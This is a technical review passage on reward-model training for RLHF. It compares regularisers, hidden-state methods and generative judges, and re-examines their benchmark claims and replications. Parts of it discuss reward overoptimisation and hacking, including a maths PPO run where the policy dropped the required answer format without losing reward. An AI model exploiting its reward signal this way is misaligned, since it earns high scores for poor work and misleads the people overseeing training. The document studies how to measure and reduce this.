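Hong and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately, which few experiments on reward models do. Their data came from UltraFeedback, which pairs each prompt with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They trained on two responses to each of 51,200 prompts and kept the other two for a familiar test set. For the unfamiliar sets, they used new prompts, responses from four language models outside the pool, or both. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the gold model and labelled every comparison.

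For the unfamiliar sets, the paper reports Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the gold model's order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, calculated from τ assuming no ties. Each cell gives the standard reward model's result, then BSR's.

| Base model | Familiar | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
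| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

New prompts barely changed the standard models' accuracy, but responses from new writers lowered it by 3 to 6 points. This suggests that reward models have more trouble with unfamiliar writers than with unfamiliar prompts, although the four new writers' responses may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank.

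BSR did better in all 12 comparisons on unfamiliar pairs, by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 on familiar pairs. We would expect this pattern from a method that improves judgement of unfamiliar responses, but the gains are small, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B they were below 0.1 points. Hong and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds but give no margins of error for these results.

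They also tested three other losses, which help to identify the cause:

- A hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), falls to zero once the gap reaches a margin m and so removes the incentive to widen it further. It beat the standard loss in only 5 of the 12 unfamiliar comparisons.
- A normalised loss divides the gap by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), which makes the size of the scores irrelevant. It was the worst method in every test. The normalised gap can't exceed √2, so the loss on a pair never falls below 0.218, however clear the preference.
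- A third loss adds −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) to push chosen scores further up and rejected scores further down. It did worse than the standard loss in every test.

The poor results of the third loss fit the theory that inflated gaps do harm. But the hinge loss acts on those gaps most directly, and its mixed results suggest that they are at most part of the problem.

### Reinforcement learning and 8-billion-parameter models

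Hong and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of the two Qwen2.5-3B reward models. They used RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, generating two responses per prompt and comparing their scores. The gold score levelled off in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with BSR. The plots show normalised gold scores, so they don't give the size of the difference in the original units. The same model, ArmoRM, also labelled the training data and judged the policies.

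For the larger test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with BSR on Skywork's cleaned dataset and compared it with Skywork's published reward model. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where relying on style lowers accuracy on hard pairs and raises it on easy ones.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
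| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

In their published abstract, Hong and colleagues claim a gain of more than 5% over the best 8-billion-parameter reward models on complex tasks. This is true of hard pairs at λ = 0.01, but overall accuracy didn't change. As with DIR at its highest setting, the model relied less on style and became slightly worse on normal pairs. Hong and colleagues defend this trade-off by citing RM-Bench's creators, who found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

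They also computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions the states use. The effective rank is 2 if two directions have equal singular values, and 1.4 if the values are in the ratio 9 to 1. For Skywork's model it rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on the unfamiliar RM-Bench data, while for BSR it stayed between 33.4 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues interpret the rise as overfitting. But the two models' ranks were almost the same on RM-Bench and differed only on the training data, and Skywork's different training settings could explain that difference.

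Finally, they used both reward models to train a policy on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 2.6% for the SFT model, 8.4% after training with Skywork's model and 9.0% with BSR. The 7% gain in the abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is 0.6 points. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The effect on length is much clearer. The average response length was 1,337 with BSR, 2,180 with Skywork's model and 2,247 for the SFT model.

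Part of this effect may come from the scale of the scores. During training, the average reward stayed between about −1 and 1 with BSR and between about −11 and −5 with Skywork's model. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. If BSR's scores vary a third as much, the same coefficient restrains the policy about three times as strongly relative to the reward. Adjusting the coefficient to the spread of each reward model's scores would show whether BSR scores length better or merely keeps the policy closer to the SFT model.

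### Why centring should help at all

Centring by itself only shifts every score by a constant, which affects neither best-of-n nor RLOO. Any benefit must therefore come from how the penalty changes the weights during training.

The printed formula for the penalty gives little reason to expect such a benefit. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the squared overall mean plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the number of pairs in a batch, so it does not include the gaps. With 128 pairs and λ = 0.001, that variance is multiplied by only 0.000008, although the factor would be larger if the software computed the penalty separately on each processor's share of the batch. Centring could still affect the gaps indirectly, because the same model weights determine both the general level of the scores and the gaps between them.

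In the experiments, accuracy on hard pairs rose by 7.8 points as λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.01. A constant shift in scores could not cause this, so the penalty did change how the model ranked some pairs. But the loss that pushes chosen and rejected scores in opposite directions also favours centred pairs, and it made results worse. If BSR's benefit is real, it probably comes from making scores smaller rather than centring them. Comparing the squared average with the average squared score would settle this, but Hong and colleagues did not run that experiment.

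An outside test found no benefit from BSR on RewardBench. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained Gemma-2B on 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. Average accuracy was 72.25% with the standard loss and 72.23% with BSR. The test covers only one small model and one benchmark, but a general improvement should appear there too.

### Penalties on the size of scores

Penalising the squared sum of each pair's scores predates BSR and originally had a different purpose. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) introduced the penalty for ensembles. Without it, the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores would make the minimum or median across models meaningless. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same penalty to a single reward model, with a coefficient of 0.001, to keep the average reward at zero.

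The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a logarithmic barrier that keeps reward scores between −5 and 5. InternLM2's developers also wanted convenience, so that the same PPO settings would work for every reward model they trained. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead limits the gap between the scores of two responses, with a maximum for each pair that depends on the responses' lengths and cosine similarity.

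*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for limiting score size. Fan, Li and colleagues trained reward models on mathematical web text without human comparisons. The start of a passage served as the prompt, its real continuation as the chosen response, and the continuations of other passages in the batch as rejected responses. Because such crude labels can produce overconfident gaps between scores and occasional extreme scores, they added a penalty on the square of every score.

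With Llama-3.2-3B, the penalty raised the peak gain on RewardBench 2 from 6.4 to 7.7 points. In best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, it raised the best accuracy gain from 2.8 points to more than 5. As n increased towards 32, accuracy with the penalised model rose and then levelled off, while accuracy with the unpenalised model peaked early and eventually fell below that of random selection.

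This result directly tests optimisation, using correct answers instead of a gold model. Since shrinking all scores equally would not change which response wins, the penalty must have changed the ranking, perhaps by removing the extreme scores that Fan and colleagues suspected. But web continuations are much noisier labels than human comparisons, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary reward model training.

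InfoRM's KL term also discourages large values in its short latent vector. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a KL term to keep predicted preference probabilities away from 1, and claims a theoretical guarantee against overoptimisation. But the paper uses "overoptimisation" to mean that these probabilities converge to 1, which is overconfidence about comparisons. A reward model can avoid this overconfidence and still rank unfamiliar responses wrongly.

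### Distances between hidden states

Xie and colleagues agree that the distance between hidden states matters, but they locate the harm in how training divides its effort between pairs. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to the weights has size

(1 − σ(gap)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Suppose a reward model gives equal scores to the two responses in each of two pairs, but the responses' hidden states are 2 apart in one pair and 40 apart in the other. The gradients have sizes 1 and 20, so the distant pair has 20 times the influence although the model is equally wrong about both pairs. The responses in close pairs often differ subtly, such as two solutions that differ by a single logical error.

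NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between the hidden states of paired responses, divided by that pair's distance. If the average is 10, pairs with distances of 2 and 40 get weights of 5 and 0.25, which change their gradients from 1 and 20 to 5 each. NormBT uses a running average, which keeps the typical weight near 1. It doesn't limit the size of the scores.

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the standard loss, whose learning rate they tuned, using two base models and two datasets. NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points, as calculated from the category scores. Most of this gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. That fits the theory, because reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states. However, removing the running average lowered reasoning accuracy on Gemma-2B from 80.7% to 65.0%, so this category is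 very sensitive to details of training.

In other tests with Gemma-2B, NormBT gained 4.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.1 on RM-Bench, both overall and on normal pairs. It also reached higher gold scores than the standard loss in best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses. The gold model was the one Yang and colleagues used for GRM, so its training data overlapped with the proxies' in the same way. Adding a normalisation layer before the head, which evens out norms but not distances, left average RewardBench accuracy at 72.25%. This is further evidence that norms themselves are not the main problem.

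Other methods specify which responses should be close together. *reWordBench* (2025) penalises differences between the scores of paraphrases, so it restricts only differences that shouldn't exist. The penalty also made reward models more robust to some changes very unlike paraphrasing, and a language-model judge preferred the responses that these reward models selected or helped to produce. Robustness did not improve on safety pairs, possibly because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

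Contrastive losses pull the representations of similar examples together and push others apart. *CLIPO* (2026) applies one to the policy during reinforcement learning on maths problems, and its plots show clearer clusters of solutions after training. The reward there is an exact check of the answer, so the experiment gives no evidence about a learned reward model's errors. A contrastive loss that separated chosen from rejected responses in a reward model would also increase the distance whose growth Hong and colleagues associate with overoptimisation.

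## Tests by other researchers and rival routes to generalisation

The groups that invented these methods reported almost all the gains described so far. Other researchers have tested InfoRM and GRM several times, but some of these tests reuse published figures instead of training new models. Xie and colleagues' run on Gemma-2B seems to be the only outside test of batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, and it showed no gain. Mao and colleagues' reward decomposition seems to have had no outside test in the 2025 and 2026 papers that compare training methods on Unified-Feedback, RewardBench or RM-Bench, so the evidence for its gains of 9 to 10 points comes from Mao and colleagues' own experiments.

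### InfoRM and GRM on a newer base model

The most informative outside test comes from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They followed Yang and colleagues' design, using LoRA to train on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, but added Gemma-2-2B, the successor to Gemma-2B. Their method, BNRM, is related to InfoRM. It computes the score as a weighted sum of non-negative random factors, and a KL penalty pushes most factors and weights towards zero.

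The table gives percentage accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, first with 40,000 comparisons and then with 400,000. Only Unified-Feedback shares its source with the training data.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5 / 76.6 | 84.2 / 86.4 | 73.3 / 75.2 | 75.7 / 77.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 75.1 / 76.9 | 84.9 / 83.9 | 74.3 / 76.3 | 77.8 / 78.2 |
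| GRM, SFT version | 75.8 / 78.9 | 85.5 / 88.2 | 74.2 / 77.5 | 77.3 / 77.7 |
| InfoRM | 73.9 / 77.3 | 83.9 / 85.4 | 74.6 / 76.3 | 79.2 / 80.7 |
| BNRM | 77.2 / 78.8 | 87.8 / 88.2 | 76.8 / 78.2 | 79.7 / 79.5 |

GRM still improved results, but by less than before. On HHH-Alignment, it gained 1.3 and 1.8 points, or three or four comparisons, whereas Yang and colleagues had found gains of 8.4 and 6.4 points with Gemma-2B. Its average gain was about 1.4 points on the three tests from other sources and 1.8 points on pairs from the training source, so these results do not show the special benefit for unfamiliar responses.

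InfoRM showed the same pattern that Miao and colleagues reported. On average, it made no difference to accuracy on pairs from the training source but raised accuracy on the other tests by 1.3 points. Almost all of this gain came from RewardBench, mainly from its difficult chat and safety categories, while accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell slightly.

When Duan and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, GRM's lead over the standard model on RewardBench grew from 1.6 to 11.3 points with 40,000 comparisons, but with 400,000 GRM was 0.6 points behind. GRM therefore seems to help most when comparisons are both few and noisy.

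BNRM's lead is hard to interpret because the researchers trained it with a learning rate five times as high as the baselines'. They used one learning rate for all the baselines and report no search for a better one. The KL penalty seems to matter little, at least on RewardBench. With 40,000 training comparisons on Gemma-2B, BNRM scored 72.5% at the chosen penalty and 72.7% at a penalty ten times weaker.

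### Why the older results look larger

Duan and colleagues report far larger gains on the original Gemma-2B. With 40,000 comparisons, InfoRM scored 83.9% on HHH-Alignment, against 70.3% for the standard model. But the figures for the standard model and GRM match those published by Yang and colleagues, so Duan's team probably copied them and trained only InfoRM and BNRM themselves.

With 400,000 comparisons, GRM scored 73.2% on Unified-Feedback with clean labels and 75.3% with a quarter of them flipped. Its HHH-Alignment score also rose, from 79.8% to 83.3%. Wrong labels should not improve accuracy, so the clean-label scores probably come from a different training setup that gave lower accuracy. InfoRM's 13.6-point gain on Gemma-2B may come more from this difference in setup than from its information penalty.

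Other papers compare new methods with the same baseline figures. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) state in *APLOT* that they took their baseline results from Yang and colleagues. APLOT requires a wider score gap on pairs with similar hidden states and close scores, which is the opposite of what methods that restrain the spread of scores do on those pairs. It still reports 81.3% on HHH-Alignment, a gain over the copied 70.3% about as large as the regularisers show. Since methods with such different aims all beat the same old baseline by 8 to 14 points, the baseline is the most likely common cause of the gains.

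*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that GRM, trained on 400,000 comparisons, scored 73.8% on Unified-Feedback and 79.6% on HHH-Alignment, both within a point of Yang and colleagues' results for the default version. With 40,000 comparisons, GRM scored 75.1% on HHH-Alignment, 3.6 points below Yang and colleagues' figure. The paper's own method, which trains the reward model on several quality ratings as well as on comparisons, scored 83.2% on HHH-Alignment with the larger dataset.

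### Policies trained against InfoRM

Higher accuracy matters less if it does not lead to better policies, and InfoRM has done poorly on this measure when tested by other researchers. In the DIR paper, Li and colleagues found that an SFT model trained against InfoRM usually lost on Arena-Hard to the same model before that training. Duan and colleagues report PPO results for the same two starting policies, with the same averages for InfoRM. Zhuo Li is an author of both papers, so these are almost certainly the same runs and don't count as a second replication.

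The averages in Duan and colleagues' table also need correcting. The table shows eight benchmarks, and BNRM's average covers only those eight, but the baselines' averages match an earlier set of nine that included a hard test called ProcessBench. Averaging the eight for every method gives the following results.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
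| Skywork | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| InfoRM | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 62.3 |

InfoRM left both policies' benchmark scores roughly unchanged. This does not contradict Miao and colleagues, because they measured preferences between chat responses, while these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. BNRM's gain with the SFT model falls from the 6.6 points in the paper to 0.2. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it falls from 12.2 to 7.5, and two benchmarks, TriviaQA and the reading test RACE, account for 7.0 of those points.

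A second group found that InfoRM failed on mathematics. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* used preference pairs built from solutions to maths problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model. It ran InfoRM with the settings Miao and colleagues recommend, 128 dimensions and β = 0.1. During PPO, the policy stopped giving answers in the required final format, and its performance collapsed.

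Compression may have contributed to the collapse. If both solutions in nearly every training pair end in the required format, the format carries almost no information about which one is better. InfoRM's penalty then pushes the network to discard it, and a policy can drop the format without losing reward. A standard reward model's loss doesn't favour the format either, but it has no term that pushes the network to discard it. The result shows that the recommended β isn't safe for every task, though retuning it for mathematics might have prevented the collapse.

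### What the newer benchmarks measure

RM-Bench has one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt, each in three versions (short, long, and long with formatting). Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives three easy, three normal and three hard pairs. A reward model that scored responses only on style would get every easy pair right, every hard pair wrong, and half the normal pairs right by guessing. Its total would be 50%, so its reliance on style would show in its score on the hard pairs but not in the total.

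GRM's gains disappear on this test. Duan and colleagues give RM-Bench results for Gemma-2B reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons:

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.6 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 57.3 |
| GRM, SFT | 32.0 | 60.5 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 30.2 | 60.3 | 79.8 | 56.8 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 33.5 | 60.8 | 76.9 | 57.0 |

All three versions of GRM did slightly worse than standard training on hard and normal pairs and slightly better on easy ones. On hard pairs, the correlation between score and length was nearly the same for the DPO version (0.483) and the standard model (0.488). This makes sense because GRM's text-generation loss protects the backbone's general features but doesn't separate style from quality. However, these are small models, and all of them score well below 50% on hard pairs.

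RewardBench 2 (2025) also makes the choice harder by having the reward model pick the one correct response out of four for most prompts, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that beats each wrong response 80% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 51% of these prompts (0.8³). This format is closer to best-of-n sampling, where one overrated response can spoil the result.

### From benchmark scores to better policies

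RewardBench 2 reports that its scores correlate strongly with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-n. It finds that the scores are a less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning, where it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. On RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the trained policy's quality, and Hong and colleagues cite this finding in defence of sum-to-zero regularisation.

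The PPO results above show that, among strong reward models, a higher RewardBench score does not always mean a better policy. BNRM scored 93.6% on the original RewardBench and Skywork's reward model 93.1%. Starting from the SFT model, BNRM produced the slightly worse policy, which averaged 62.3% on the eight benchmarks against 62.8%. *APLOT* used the same starting policy and, apparently, a reward model that scored only 92.1%, and its policy averaged 64.5%. The policies rank in the reverse order of their reward models' scores, but three reward models are far too few to establish a negative correlation.

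The starting policy also matters. BNRM's policy was half a point worse than Skywork's when training started from the SFT model but 7.4 points better when it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a single benchmark score for the reward model can't predict both results.

### Ensembles and better data

An ensemble of three reward models triples the compute needed for training and scoring, but on Gemma-2-2B it gained only 0.5 points on average on tests from other sources. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, it was as good as GRM, but with 400,000 it lost 2.5 points on HHH-Alignment. BNRM, GRM and InfoRM each train a single network, and BNRM lengthened the training of an 8-billion-parameter reward model by only 1.3%, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours. The other researchers' tests did not include weight averaging, although it had matched InfoRM on AlpacaFarm in Miao and colleagues' conference paper.

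Changing the base model made a larger difference than any of these methods. With 40,000 comparisons, a standard reward model scored 70.3% on HHH-Alignment with Gemma-2B and 84.2% with Gemma-2-2B. Different groups trained the two models, so part of the gap may come from their training settings, but with the newer base model there was much less room for a regulariser to improve the score.

*APLOT*'s advantage on RewardBench also disappeared when it was trained on cleaner comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, it beat the standard reward model's score, which was copied from earlier work, by 9.6 points. With Skywork's selected comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 92.1%, while Skywork's own reward model scored 92.5% with the ordinary loss. APLOT still led by 1.6 points on RM-Bench. Continuing to train Skywork's finished reward model with APLOT raised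 its RewardBench score to 94.4%, but there was no control that continued with the ordinary loss for equally long.

Skywork pursued this route much further with its V2 reward models (2025). People and language models together curated a pool of 40 million comparisons, and Skywork trained the reward models on about 26 million of them. Most of the work goes into preparing the data, and scoring a response takes no more computation than before. However, one of the V2 models often failed to change its preference when the prompt changed in RMGAP.

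These results can't separate the value of more data from that of cleaner data. But selection seems to matter more than volume, since Aouad and colleagues measured slow growth and Ray2333 got a large improvement from Skywork's first, much smaller collection.

### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Adversarial training deals with unfamiliar responses most directly, by adding them to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains a policy to find poor responses that the reward model scores highly, then uses them as the rejected responses in new comparisons. This adds a round of reinforcement learning and another round of reward model training. The reward model learns from the kind of response that later optimisation would otherwise have produced, but only from the examples this search finds.

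The paraphrase penalty in *reWordBench* is a milder version that needs no search. To test it in use, the researchers drew 64 responses to each prompt from an SFT model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the SFT model on those responses. The resulting policies won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the SFT model. This shows that the reward model is useful, but it does not measure the benefit of the paraphrases, because policies trained with a standard reward model would also be expected to beat the SFT model.

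### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model writes an analysis of the responses before judging them. It can work through a calculation or check a requirement step by step, while a reward model with a scoring head must compute its score in a single pass through the network.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained such judges on 74,000 comparisons in mathematics, code and safety. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each subject. A student model then wrote its own judgements, and the matching specialist guided it token by token. The researchers compared the student with a judge trained by reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once.

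The table sets RM-OPD beside two reward models with scoring heads on RM-Bench. The figures come from different groups, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| GRM, Llama-3-8B | 90.0 | 62.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no reward training | 78.3 | 82.5 | 56.7 |
| RM-OPD, same base model | 92.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 |

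RM-OPD is about 30 points ahead of both on mathematics, a far larger difference than any regulariser has produced on this benchmark. Most of this advantage existed before training, since the base model already scored 82.5% when the researchers prompted it to judge. The advantage on code is small, and Skywork's reward model is better on safety.

RM-OPD's training included mathematics, code and safety, so these results are weak evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar subjects. Su and colleagues tested chat and content writing separately, with mixed results. On normal chat pairs from RM-Bench, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, the base model 59.4% and the judge trained on mixed data 58.1%. On another benchmark, RMB, RM-OPD beat the mixed judge by 5.3 points at picking the best piece of creative writing from several, and by 6.8 points on professional content. But in comparing two pieces of creative writing,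 it scored 65.0% to the mixed judge's 67.7%. The gains from reasoning before the verdict in mathematics have not yet carried over to writing.

How well a generative judge generalised also depended on which subject it was trained on and which it was tested on. Training the base model only on mathematics lowered its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9% but raised its accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6%. Training the same model only on safety improved its accuracy on both mathematics and code by 6 to 7 points.

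RM-OPD's main disadvantage is the number of tokens it generates to score responses. It averages 4,395 tokens per judgement when its teachers receive written criteria, and 3,488 when they don't. Finding the best of 64 responses by knockout takes 63 pairwise judgements, or about 277,000 tokens per prompt at the higher average. A reward model with a scoring head processes each of the 64 responses once and generates no tokens.

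*RLBFF* (2025) also provides evidence from trained policies, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B against a generative reward model and, for comparison, against a Bradley-Terry one. The policy trained against the generative model scored well above the other on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and WildBench, a test built from real user requests. This kind of evidence matters most because the policy had every opportunity to exploit its reward model. However, the policy was trained on the same dataset as the generative reward model, so that model had already been trained on the prompts and only the responses were new.

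A study of value models gives a possible reason why writing helps. A value model estimates from a partial solution how likely the policy is to eventually succeed. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Models that gave a number in a single pass hardly improved with size and varied widely between seeds, while models that reasoned in writing first became more accurate as they grew. The researchers argue that a single pass has a fixed number of steps, which may be too few for some calculations at any practical size.

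Checking a long proof could be similarly hard for a reward model with a scoring head. But a value model must also predict what a particular policy will write next, and even GPT-5 did this badly without information about that policy. Shan and colleagues treat reward models as a separate problem, so their experiments support the case for generative reward models only by analogy.

### Use in released reward models

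Few developers of released reward models report using the methods covered here. The clearest exception is Ray2333's GRM series. InternLM2's developers limit the size of scores with their own barrier. Skywork kept the ordinary loss and architecture for its first reward models and concentrated on the data. The DIR paper comes from Alibaba but does not say that a released Qwen model uses the method. InfoRM, sum-to-zero regularisation and the reward decomposition seem to appear only in research papers and their code.

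The two exceptions do not stand out on RM-Bench. *APLOT* reproduces a comparison by the benchmark's creators in which the released 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 68.2% and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 68.3%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which used selected data and no regulariser, scored 70.1%. The three models differ in base model and training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of a regulariser, but it may explain why developers choosing between reward models have had little reason to adopt one.
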